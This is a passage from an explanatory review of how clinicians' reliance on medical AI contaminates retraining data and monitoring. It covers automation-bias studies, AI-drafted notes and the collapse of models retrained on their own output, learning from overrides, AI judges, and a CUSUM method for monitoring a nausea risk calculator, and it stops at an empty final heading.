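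Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers is weak evidence against the mammography result.

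*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a breast imaging simulation with radiology residents. The residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Their BI-RADS accuracy was 72.7% and 62.0% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Early-stage residents accounted for most of the decline.

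These comparisons set wrong advice against right advice, so the differences they find include the benefit of right advice. To estimate how many labels the AI contaminates, researchers need to know what readers would have recorded without it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) comes closer to measuring this, because participants interpreted each X-ray before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points (9.6 among students) when the AI was wrong, and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. But people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, so this design could understate the effect in ordinary use.

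Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. According to the review, nobody has run a comparable experiment on live ultrasound, where the person holding the probe chooses which images to record.

### The 77.5% figure from lung pathology

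The highest recent figure comes from a trial with real AI errors instead of planted ones. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases with and without a model called PulmoFoundation, at least four weeks apart. The order of the two readings was random. The pathologists had to tell primary lung tumours from metastases, benign tissue from malignant, and one common type of lung cancer from another, and to identify where a metastasis had come from.

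The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI, and in 93 of those (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's. Guo and colleagues describe this as adopting the AI's error, but each pathologist had also diagnosed the same case without AI, and most had been wrong then too.

| Diagnosis without AI | Diagnosis with the wrong AI answer shown | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22 |
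| Right | Same wrong answer as the AI | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer as the AI | 81 |
| Wrong | Another wrong answer | 1 |

Pathologists had been right without AI in 34 of the 120 readings, and in 12 of those 34 (35%) they switched to the AI's wrong answer. The 35% figure is a better estimate of automation bias than 77.5%, but it is still imprecise because the 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists.

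Some of the other 81 labels may also be contaminated. Of these, 36 come from three tasks with only two possible answers, so a pathologist who was wrong without AI had already given the AI's wrong answer. The other 45 concern the origin of a metastasis, which had five possible answers, and some pathologists may have switched from one wrong answer to another. Between 12 and 57 of the 93 matching labels would therefore have been different without the AI.

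A model retrained on these diagnoses would learn its own mistake from all 93, whatever the reason for the match. But hiding the AI's answer would have helped only a little. For the cases the AI got wrong, the pathologists gave 34 correct labels without seeing its answer and 26 after seeing it. Hiding it would also have made the labels worse overall, since the pathologists were wrong in 16.8% of readings without AI and 8.3% with it.

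### Why copied errors do more damage than random ones

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 head scans and gets 5% of them wrong. Readers adopt 75% of its errors, correct the rest and make no mistakes of their own. Of the 500 errors, 375 become labels, so 3.75% of the labels are wrong. That would be a respectable error rate for a medical dataset if the errors were scattered at random.

But all 375 copied errors are on scans that the model misread. Suppose all 500 misread scans show harmless calcium deposits that look like blood. Liu and colleagues found several false alarms of this sort. The next table compares the 375 copied errors with 375 errors scattered at random across the archive.

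| | Copied errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among all 10,000 scans | 375 | 375 |
| Wrong labels among the 500 misread scans | 375 (75%) | About 19 (3.75%) |
| What the next model probably learns about such scans | They show a bleed | They show no bleed |

When label errors are random, correct labels on similar scans outnumber the wrong ones, so training can average the errors out and the next model improves. When readers copy the AI's errors, they label three-quarters of the calcified scans "bleed", and the next model would probably repeat all 500 mistakes, including the 125 that readers had corrected. The Toronto researchers also found a model's own errors harder to detect in its training data than random ones.

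Real errors are rarely grouped this neatly. If the archive also contained 500 calcified scans that the model had read correctly, only 37.5% of the labels on calcified scans would be wrong, and retraining could reduce the errors. Copied labels do the most harm when a model is consistently wrong about a recognisable kind of case.

Measuring the model against the readers' labels would hide the problem. The labels match the model's answers on the 9,500 scans it gets right and on the 375 errors the readers copied, so its measured accuracy is 98.75% when its true accuracy is 95%. A perfect replacement would disagree with the 375 wrong labels and score 96.25%, so a hospital that used these labels to choose between the two would keep the old model.

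Agreement with readers can also understate the AI's accuracy. In the lung trial, pathologists agreed with the AI in 93.0% of readings, although it was right in 97.7%, because they rejected 6.7% of its correct answers. In the head scan example, agreement would overstate accuracy only if readers rejected fewer than about 3.9% of the correct answers. Readers seem most likely to reject so few when the task is easy or they trust the AI a great deal. Without independent labels, a hospital can't tell whether its figure is too high or too low.

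Agreement between readers is a poor check too. The orthopaedic guide recommends measuring it before training with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the lung trial, a similar statistic, Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.55 without AI to 0.76 with it. Much of the rise presumably came from more correct diagnoses, but readers who copy the same wrong answer also agree with each other.

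### Detection skill after routine use of AI

Readers can correct an AI only if they can recognise its mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that this ability may fade with routine use of AI. They studied colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on the live video. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

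The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

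*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way. It treats the result as an early signal because the study was not randomised and lasted only a few months in one country. A seasonal change, a different mix of patients or some other trend at the centres could also have lowered the rate.

A larger trial in Norway did not find the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

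| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced group includes odds of detection 24% lower than before, and several inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Doctors also gain experience over the years such a trial takes, which could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues make the same point about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline either.

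The two main studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. This would reassure a hospital that plans to switch its AI off, but it would not protect training data, because readers produce those labels while they are using the AI every day.

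In the head scan example, readers corrected 125 of the AI's 500 errors. If that number fell by a fifth, roughly the relative drop in the Polish study, they would correct 100, and 4.0% of the labels would be wrong instead of 3.75%. The model's measured accuracy would still rise from 98.75% to 99%, because readers would be correcting fewer of its errors. The drop may be a different size for head scans, since finding polyps on live video is a different skill from rejecting false marks on a CT scan. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, expects a similar loss in bone marrow analysis, where pathologists who leave routine slides to an AI may lose the practice they need to notice its mistakes.

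### Recording a judgement before the AI's answer

The most direct safeguard is to have readers enter an answer before they see the AI's. Adam and colleagues proposed something similar for intensive care. In Oslo, the AI's result could have stayed hidden until the radiologist entered a first impression, though this would sometimes delay a useful warning about a bleed. Readers may also take less care over a first answer when they know they will see the AI's next.

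A reader's first answer, given before seeing the AI's, shows which labels changed afterwards but not which changes were mistakes. If the lung pathologists' unaided diagnoses are used as the first answers, 473 readings changed from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Discarding every label that changed to match the AI's answer would remove those 473 correct labels along with between 12 and 57 wrong ones. Training on the first answers alone would double the share of wrong labels.

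Asking readers why they changed their minds might help to identify which labels need checking. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some radiology residents who changed a mammogram's category after seeing the AI's output said it had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted the AI more than themselves. A developer could send the second group's cases to an expert. Gitau recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm an AI recommendation before it enters the record. That would document who accepted it, but a reader can confirm a recommendation without forming an independent opinion.

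### Blinded second readings

A hospital can also have a second reader label a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's answer or the first report. The patients' doctors still get the AI-assisted report, so these patients don't go without the AI's help as hold-out patients do. The sample also shows how often the AI changes what readers record, and developers can test new versions of the AI on it.

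However, a blinded reading of 500 of the 10,000 head scans would do little to clean the archive, because it would cover about 25 of the AI's errors and leave 95% of the copied labels unchanged. If blinded readers did no better on those 25 than the lung pathologists did without AI, they would label only seven correctly. For difficult cases, a hospital would need a panel of experts or a better test. Where experts still disagree, as they often do about borderline bone marrow cells, Gitau suggests recording the disagreement as a probability so that training does not treat a doubtful label as certain.

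Checking the cases where the AI is least confident would be more efficient than checking cases at random. In the lung trial, all 15 of the AI's errors were among its 242 least confident cases, so experts could have caught them by reviewing just over a third of the total. This may stop working after a few rounds of retraining, because a model trained on labels copied from the AI would probably become more confident in its old mistakes. Also checking a smaller random sample of high-confidence cases would guard against that.

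### Labels from biopsy and follow-up

A later, more thorough test can give the right answer in cases that readers get wrong on their own. Pathologists examine a quick frozen section during surgery, then make the final diagnosis on fully processed tissue. Guo and colleagues used that final diagnosis as the correct answer for the benign-or-malignant task. Such labels stay independent of the AI only if the pathologist who makes the final diagnosis doesn't rely on it.

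They also exist only for patients someone decided to test. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a tumour, nobody takes a biopsy, and the scan stays labelled as normal until the cancer causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan. Hospitals can find some of these cases by following patients for a year or more, but those labels arrive too late for the kind of rapid retraining tried in Oslo.

AI can also reduce the number of confirmatory tests. Guo and colleagues propose using PulmoFoundation to help pathologists decide which protein stains to order for a tumour. At their chosen thresholds, a laboratory could have skipped 323 of 726 stains because the model confidently predicted a positive result. Of those predictions, 96.6% were correct. About 11 were wrong, and without the stains the laboratory would have had no result to correct them.

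For a later version of the model, the missing results matter more than those 11 errors. Of the 726 stains, 61% were positive, but only about 33% of the remaining 403 would be. A model retrained on those alone would greatly underestimate how often stains are positive. If the developers filled the gaps with the old model's predictions, they would be training the new model on answers no reader had checked. The laboratory could instead order the stain anyway for a random tenth of the skipped cases, about 32 here, and the developers could count each of those results ten times.

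## AI-drafted notes and clinicians' edits as training data

A language model can write a whole document for the patient's record, whereas an imaging model marks a scan. An ambient scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts a note. Other systems draft a discharge summary from the notes staff wrote during a hospital stay. A clinician reads the draft, edits it or leaves it unchanged, and signs it. Developers may later use the signed documents to train the next drafting model, with the text itself as the label.

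If a draft wrongly lists a drug as stopped and the doctor signs it without noticing, the error becomes a training label copied from the AI's draft. It can also cause errors in other models that take diagnoses or medications from the notes.

### How much AI text enters the record

In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals already used generative AI clinically and another 24.7% planned to adopt it soon, according to figures cited in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's system now drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week.

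Clinicians change many of these drafts considerably. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts with signed notes at University of California Health, which has piloted two commercial scribes since late 2023. Across 62,811 note sections, clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences (about 3.4 per section), reworded 52,542 (about 0.8) and added 165,939 (about 2.6). However, a heavily rewritten sentence counts as one deletion and one addition.

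The averages combine clinicians who edited very differently. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identifies 28 clinicians (13.5%) who edited heavily, apparently restructuring whole drafts. Clinicians differed most in editing the history of the patient's illness and least in editing the physical examination. The share of model-written text in a signed note therefore depends on the clinician and the section.

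Zhou and colleagues also found that clinicians added hedging terms, words such as "likely" that express doubt, more often than they removed them. But the reworded passages had 49% more hedging terms after editing and were also 43% longer, so the rate per word hardly changed. The edits are therefore weak evidence that the drafts sound too certain, or that a model trained on unedited drafts would learn to sound that way.

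### Four generations of training on AI text

He and colleagues studied an extreme case in which nobody edits the AI's output. They trained a model on documents written by clinicians and had it generate a new set. They then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on that set alone, and repeated this until they had four generations trained only on AI output. Because they used a fresh copy each time, any decline came from the data.

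The experiment covered several kinds of text, as well as images. Most of the text experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Experiment | Measure | Start | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | Different words used | 12,078 | About 200 |
| General clinical notes | Different medical terms used | 656 | 222 |
| Discharge instructions | Actionable content per 1,000 words | 7.89 | 1.18 |
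| Reports written from real X-rays | Different words used | 8,186 | 94 |
| Reports written from real X-rays | False reassurance | 13.3% | 40.3% |
| Artificial X-rays | Share that appear to show men | 53% | 70% |

False reassurance means that a report mentions no acute findings when the X-ray shows a critical condition. Rare findings disappeared first. By the fourth generation, the sampled X-ray reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures, and mostly mentioned pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Even in models that wrote reports from real X-rays, detection of fluid around the lungs fell from 83% to almost zero.

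The results for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) contradict each other. In one analysis, detection fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the fourth generation found a pneumothorax in 95.2% of all X-rays and also classified 95.2% of them as normal. The second analysis may have counted the phrase "no pneumothorax" as a finding, since radiologists routinely write it in normal reports.

Ordinary monitoring could miss the decline. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict the next word of a text, rose from 17 to 787 on real clinical notes but was low on text like their own output. A hospital that tested a new version on recent AI-written notes could therefore conclude that the model had improved.

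Counting distinct words can also mislead. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on notes about glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled because the model added irrelevant words, but terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

### What physicians had to rewrite

The researchers then asked two physicians to edit 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. Four versions of the model had each written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which version had written which summary. Edit distance is the number of characters changed as a percentage of the original length.

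| Version | Training data | Mean edit distance | AI text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | Summaries by clinicians | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Generation 2 | Output of generation 1 | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| Generations 3 and 4 | Output of the previous generation | 87.6% on average | Under 22% |

Generation 1 in this test learned from real summaries, so the 56.8% is a baseline rather than an effect of contamination. One round of training on AI output added 8.6 percentage points, which is within the uncertainty of the baseline (95% confidence interval 46.9% to 66.7%). The further increase of about 22 points in generations 3 and 4 is much clearer. Edit distance can also overstate how much of the text was wrong, since adding missing information to a short summary changes many characters.

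The high baseline suggests that the original model was already poor at the task. A hospital would presumably not deploy a system whose drafts needed this much rewriting, so the test is better evidence of the direction of the change than of how much editing a current product would need.

### Adding real reports

He and colleagues tested three ways to slow the decline: mixing in real data, generating more AI data and filtering the data for quality. The text experiments used GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation, except where the number of AI-generated reports rose to 25,000.

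| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports, generation 4 |
|---|---|
| AI text only | 211.5 |
| AI text only, growing to five times the amount | 346.6 |
| 25% real reports | 8.19 |
| 25% real reports, with filtering | 8.09 |
| 50% real reports | 6.81 |
| 75% real reports | 6.21 |

The model trained on real reports alone had a perplexity of about 5.4, so replacing a quarter of the AI text with real reports removed almost all of the increase. More AI text made the results worse. The filter kept the AI-written reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports, to preserve rare cases. Filtering barely changed perplexity but raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93.

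Even 93 words is far too few for a radiology report. The unfiltered mix did worse on this measure (43 words) than AI text alone (62), which is hard to reconcile with the mix's much lower perplexity. He and colleagues conclude that at least 50–75% real data may be necessary, though they expect the threshold to vary. For artificial X-rays, a filtered mix with 25% real images nearly matched the quality of an unfiltered mix with 50%.

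### How closely this resembles a hospital archive

A hospital would rarely retrain a drafting model on AI text alone. Suppose it has 400,000 notes from before it adopted AI and adds 100,000 a year. AI drafts half of the new notes, and 60% of the text in their signed versions comes from the draft. After two years, AI-written text makes up 10% of the archive, well below 25%, the smallest share in the mixes that He and colleagues tested.

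The share of AI-written text in the training data depends heavily on which notes the developers use. If they train only on the latest year's notes, the share is 30%, or 60% if AI also drafts every note. Discarding old records also sped up the damage in the Toronto simulations.

In some experiments, the model also had no patient to describe. GPT-2, for example, generated X-ray reports from only an opening word, whereas an AI scribe works from a real conversation. Models given real X-rays or medication lists also got worse, so real input does not prevent the problem when the training text is entirely AI-written.

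The largest difference from hospital practice is human correction. He and colleagues argue that their physician test shows that informal review is not enough, because fluent text can get past a busy clinician. This is plausible, but the test did not measure it, because the two physicians were assigned to correct each summary, and they rewrote almost nine-tenths of the worst ones. Each new generation learned from the unedited output. Training on the physicians' corrected versions would have been closer to hospital practice.

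Editing may also remove some errors better than others. In the X-ray experiment, the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20% while missing findings became far more common. A doctor can see an invented finding in the draft, but has to remember or check the source to notice a missing one. The errors left in a real archive may therefore be mostly omissions, and adding old notes would reduce their share of the data without correcting them.

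### When a correct edit teaches the model to invent

Clinicians already correct many AI-drafted notes, which gives developers a ready source of training data. However, an edit can be right for the patient and still be a bad example for the model. A doctor may add information the model never had, such as a blood result that arrived after the draft or something a relative said in the corridor. If developers train the model to produce the edited note from the original input, it learns to invent plausible blood results.

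Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, call such changes ungrounded edits. They examined 30,000 encounters from a commercial scribe and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one. The clinician's addition is presumably true and does not come from the AI, so these labels are not contaminated. More careful editing could increase the number of ungrounded edits.

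Real clinician edits are not publicly available, so the researchers built a partly artificial dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small language models drafted summaries of each stay. GPT-5.5 then rewrote the drafts to match the content and style of the summaries clinicians had written, and the researchers trained each small model on the rewritten versions.

Training on all the edits made the models include more of what clinicians had written but also made them less faithful to the patient's earlier notes. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94, another from 2.92 to 1.95, and the third from 2.32 to 2.14.

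The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to sort the edits and undo the ungrounded ones before training. Training on these filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten admissions. In eight, the notes supported the untrained model's summary better than the summary from the model trained on all edits. In nine, the model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model.

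The test covered only ten admissions, and the simulated edits were probably more thorough than those a busy doctor would make. For one model's summaries, the filter matched experts' judgments of whether the notes supported an edit about 78% of the time, so it would keep some ungrounded edits and remove some grounded ones. The dataset may also lack notes that the clinicians had, which would make some grounded edits look ungrounded. Most of the researchers had positions at Abridge, which makes AI documentation tools and would benefit from a reliable way to learn from edits.

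### Learning from overrides

Clinicians also correct AI by rejecting its recommendations. Reviews have found that they override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Hospitals usually treat these overrides as a failure of the alerts, but *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them as training data. When a doctor chooses a different treatment from the one recommended, the choice shows which of the two the doctor preferred for that patient. Chatbot developers train their models on similar comparisons made by human raters.

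The difficulty is that clinicians override for different reasons, and Singh and colleagues propose a different response to each.

| Reason for the override | What the developers should change |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the system does not | The information the system receives |
| The clinician disagrees on the same information | The recommendation model |
| There is no time or staff to follow the advice | Nothing; leave the case out of training |
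| A local protocol requires something else | The system's description of the workplace |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence | The estimate of the clinician's capability, and perhaps the support offered |

The first row covers the same kind of correction as an ungrounded edit. Where possible, giving the model the missing information is better than filtering out the correction.

The last row matters because a good recommendation may be unpopular. Suppose a system advises 50 primary care clinicians to start a heart failure drug, and 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they have never prescribed it. A model that counts every choice equally learns to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They address it by giving more weight to capable clinicians. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a* to the recommendation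 *r* is

P(*a* preferred to *r*) = σ(β(κ) × [R(*a*) − R(*r*)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

R is the estimated value of each option for this patient in this workplace, and σ turns the difference in R between options into a probability. κ is the clinician's capability in that field, from 0 to 1, so a more capable clinician's choices count for more in training.

In a simplified example, each choice is a weighted vote. If an experienced clinician's vote counts three times as much as an inexperienced one's, the 15 experienced clinicians who accept the drug outweigh the 35 inexperienced ones who do not, by 45 to 35. If an experienced vote counts twice as much, the experienced group loses 35 to 30. The correction therefore depends on choosing the right weights and knowing which clinicians are capable.

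Singh and colleagues estimate capability partly from how well the current recommendation model predicts a clinician's choices. They acknowledge that this is circular. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought is easy to predict, so the system could rate that clinician as highly capable and count each acceptance as an endorsement, even when it reflects automation bias. They suggest limiting the weights at first and watching for clinicians who accept almost every recommendation.

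Weighting can also amplify a bias that the most trusted clinicians share. If an organisation's experienced doctors all refer too few patients to cardiology, the model learns their habit faster than it would with equal weights. It then stops suggesting referrals, so clinicians have no suggestion to override and the records contain no sign of the mistake, as in the ECMO example. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally testing low-rated recommendations and tracking those the system no longer makes.

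The framework's main safeguard is to reject a new model if the actions it recommends are associated with worse patient outcomes. But doctors may refer sicker patients more often, which would make referral look harmful. The check therefore needs the causal methods described for the cancer model. It also misses outcomes missing from the records, such as a slow decline at home. All the authors work at Altitude, which developed the framework while running such a system. They have not yet reported a validation.

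### AI judges as a source of labels

Clinicians cannot review a million notes a week, so some developers use another language model, called an AI judge, to grade the notes against written criteria. Developers may use its grades to monitor quality, choose between versions or label training data. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the last two uses make the judge part of the treatment it is supposed to evaluate, because the next model learns to produce whatever the judge grades highly.

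They give the example of a scribe that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge misses the omission, the note passes, and training on such grades could make the omission more common. A test they cite of eight judge designs gives this concern some support. The judges were good at detecting added or altered facts, but little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed.

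A judge can have this weakness and still agree with clinicians on most notes. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes every note agrees with the clinicians on 95 and misses all five unsafe ones. A judge's results can also depend on how its instruction is worded. In an audit of three commercial scribes, rewording only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

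Abou Mrad and colleagues want developers to compare each changed system with the version it would replace, on a sealed set of cases not used in development. The assessors should be independent of the judge and not know its scores or which system wrote each text. Once developers use the results to revise the system, the set is no longer independent.

To show that AI labels can replace clinicians' labels, developers would also need to train two models that differ only in where their labels came from, with the same base model, cases, number of labels, training method and computing power. They would set in advance how much worse the model trained on AI labels may be. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective study of this kind that used clinical measures independent of the judge. The closest study compared physician-revised grading criteria with automatically drafted ones, and only on benchmarks.

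The same question applies to the filter that Jeong and colleagues used, since GPT-5.5 decided which edits became training data. They showed that training on the filtered edits worked better than training on all of them, but they did not show that GPT-5.5 could replace clinicians in choosing the edits.

### Tagging AI-influenced text and pausing retraining

All these methods work better if developers know which parts of the record came from an AI. He et al. call for permanent tags on AI-generated content and a minimum share of verified human-written data in retraining. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) describes a more specific mechanism, the "Reification Circuit Breaker".

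Stummer proposes tagging each AI suggestion that a clinician includes in the record with the model's version, its confidence and whether the clinician changed the suggestion. Software would track the share of tagged data in each proposed training set. If the share exceeded a limit, automatic retraining would stop while people investigated whether the AI's influence was amplifying errors or reflected good advice. Stummer suggests a limit of 15% as a starting point. He knows of no production system that does this, and he has not tested the proposal.

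In the example archive, where AI drafts half of the new notes, 10% of all notes would have a tag after one year and about 17% after two. Retraining would therefore pause during the second year, when the share passed the 15% limit, regardless of the drafts' quality. A developer who used only the latest year's notes would exceed the limit immediately. Where most notes start as AI drafts, the limit would effectively ban automatic retraining on recent data.

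A low share can also be dangerous when the outcome is rare. In the earlier intensive care example with a false positive rate of 9%, the model's warnings would have influenced at most about 10% of the 30,000 records, but 45% of the new deaths would have been false. Stummer proposes tracking the share separately for each type of code, which could reveal such a concentration. Tags on text would still miss averted outcomes, because the record of a patient who recovers after a warning may contain no AI-written text.

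Tagging requires access to the documentation software, and clinicians may feel that it monitors their judgement. A tag that records only whether the clinician changed the draft also doesn't show whether they read it. Hospitals could learn more by keeping the original draft alongside the signed note. Zhou and colleagues matched drafts to signed notes sentence by sentence, and the same comparison would show developers how much of each note came from the AI. They could then limit the amount of unedited text instead of the number of AI-assisted notes.

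## Monitoring a risk calculator when treatment changes the outcome

A hospital must check whether a model still works before retraining it, which is difficult when clinicians act on the model's predictions. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a monitoring method for this situation and tried it on a calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The calculator estimates a patient's risk under standard care, and an anaesthetist could use the estimate to decide who should get extra anti-nausea drugs. The researchers work at the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

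### Why a sound calculator seems to overestimate risk

Suppose 1,000 patients have surgery. The calculator predicts a 60% risk of nausea for 400 of them and a 20% risk for the other 600, and both figures are correct for patients who get no extra anti-nausea drugs. Anaesthetists give the drugs to 80% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group, and the drugs halve the risk.

| Predicted risk | Extra drugs | Patients | Predicted cases | Recorded cases |
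|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 320 | 192 | 96 |
| 60% | No | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| 20% | Yes | 60 | 12 | 6 |
| 20% | No | 540 | 108 | 108 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 360 | 258 |

The calculator predicted 360 cases and the hospital recorded 258, so the calculator seems to overestimate risk by 40%. If the developers recalibrated it to these records, the high-risk group's score would fall from 60% to 36%. Anaesthetists who give anti-nausea drugs to patients with scores above 50% would then stop giving them to this group, and its nausea rate would return to 60%.

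The septic shock model that Balcarcel and colleagues use as an illustration would fail the same check, because prompt treatment prevents much of the low blood pressure it predicts. They call this a negative feedback loop and warn that clinicians may lose trust in the model and stop using it, although it is helping patients. The ECMO model, an example of a positive loop, would pass. A hospital that relied on this check could therefore drop the septic shock model and keep using the ECMO model, even though the ECMO model is harmful.

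In the table, predicted and recorded cases agree for patients who got no extra drugs, so monitoring only those patients would help, but overall measures of accuracy can still mislead. Suppose the hospital counts a prediction as wrong if a patient scored above 50% has no nausea or a patient scored below 50% has it. Among the 620 untreated patients, 22.6% of predictions are wrong. If anaesthetists lose some trust in the calculator and treat only 30% of the high-risk group, more high-risk patients go untreated and the figure rises to 26.8%, even though neither the calculator nor the patients have changed.

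Feng and colleagues simulated a change in clinicians' trust and found that a chart of the misclassification rate raised far more false alarms than it should have. Growing trust would lower the rate and could hide a real decline in performance.

### Comparing patients with the same predicted risk

The researchers instead monitor conditional performance, comparing untreated patients only with others who have the same predicted risk. If 60% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 60% get nausea, the calculator is accurate for them, regardless of how many patients with that risk the anaesthetists leave untreated. If anaesthetists also consider other recorded features, such as age, the comparison has to account for those too.

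Untreated patients may still differ from treated patients with the same score. The method therefore needs one of two assumptions.

**Conditional exchangeability** is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding used in the radiotherapy example, applied here to patients with the same score and recorded features. It fails if an anaesthetist gives extra drugs to patients who mention travel sickness and nobody records the travel sickness. The untreated patients would then be less prone to nausea than their scores suggest.

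The assumption of **time-constant selection bias** allows untreated patients to differ in risk from all patients with the same score, as long as the difference stays the same over time. Suppose 60% of all patients with a given score would get nausea if untreated, but only 50% of those who actually go untreated get it, because anaesthetists choose the most susceptible patients for treatment. If everyone's untreated risk later rises by five points, the rate among the untreated rises from 50% to 55%. The hospital still underestimates the risk by ten points, but it measures the change correctly.

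The second assumption fails if anaesthetists start to rely more on their own judgement, because the difference between treated and untreated patients then changes. In the researchers' worst case, this happened at the same moment as the calculator's performance fell, and the chance of detecting the fall dropped by 30%. They consider this unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when performance fell. But Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that users may notice a failing tool before the monitoring does. Even if clinicians took a few weeks to notice, they could still cause much of that drop in detection.

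### How the chart works

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small errors until a lasting change stands out from chance. Suppose the risk of nausea in a group rises from 20% to 30% while the expected risk stays at 20%. Each patient who gets nausea adds 0.8 to the total, and each patient who doesn't subtracts 0.2. After 100 patients the total will be about 10, whereas chance alone would typically move it by about 4 in either direction.

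Feng and colleagues adapt this idea to untreated patients in five steps.

1. The hospital collects outcomes from an initial group of untreated patients, during a period when it believes nothing is changing. From these it estimates how often patients with each score get nausea.
2. For each later untreated patient, the program subtracts the expected risk from the outcome, which is 1 for nausea and 0 for none. It estimates the expected risk from earlier patients only.
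3. It multiplies this difference by the patient's score and any other features in the comparison. Without this step, errors in opposite directions among high-risk and low-risk patients could cancel out.
4. Nobody knows when a change might have begun, so the program adds up the results from every possible starting point and plots the largest total.
5. It raises an alarm when that total exceeds a control limit.

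For the logistic version of the method, the plotted value after patient *t* is

*C(t)* = max over *s* ≤ *t* of ‖ Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) *Z*ᵢ ‖, summing from patient *s* to patient *t*,

where *Y*ᵢ is the outcome, *p*ᵢ the expected risk and *Z*ᵢ the list of features, including the score. The bars combine the totals for the different features into one number by adding their sizes.

The control limit has to change because the mix of untreated patients changes when developers update the model or clinicians change how they use it. The program therefore simulates many sets of outcomes for the patients who have arrived, assuming their risks have not changed. It then sets the limit so that only a chosen share of the simulated charts cross it. If a hospital accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm over 2,000 patients and simulates 1,000 charts, about five should cross the limit in the first 100 patients and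 about 100 by the end.

The chart detects changes from the initial period, so a calculator that was wrong from the start may never trigger an alarm. The hospital needs to check the calculator's calibration separately before it relies on the chart.

### What the simulations found

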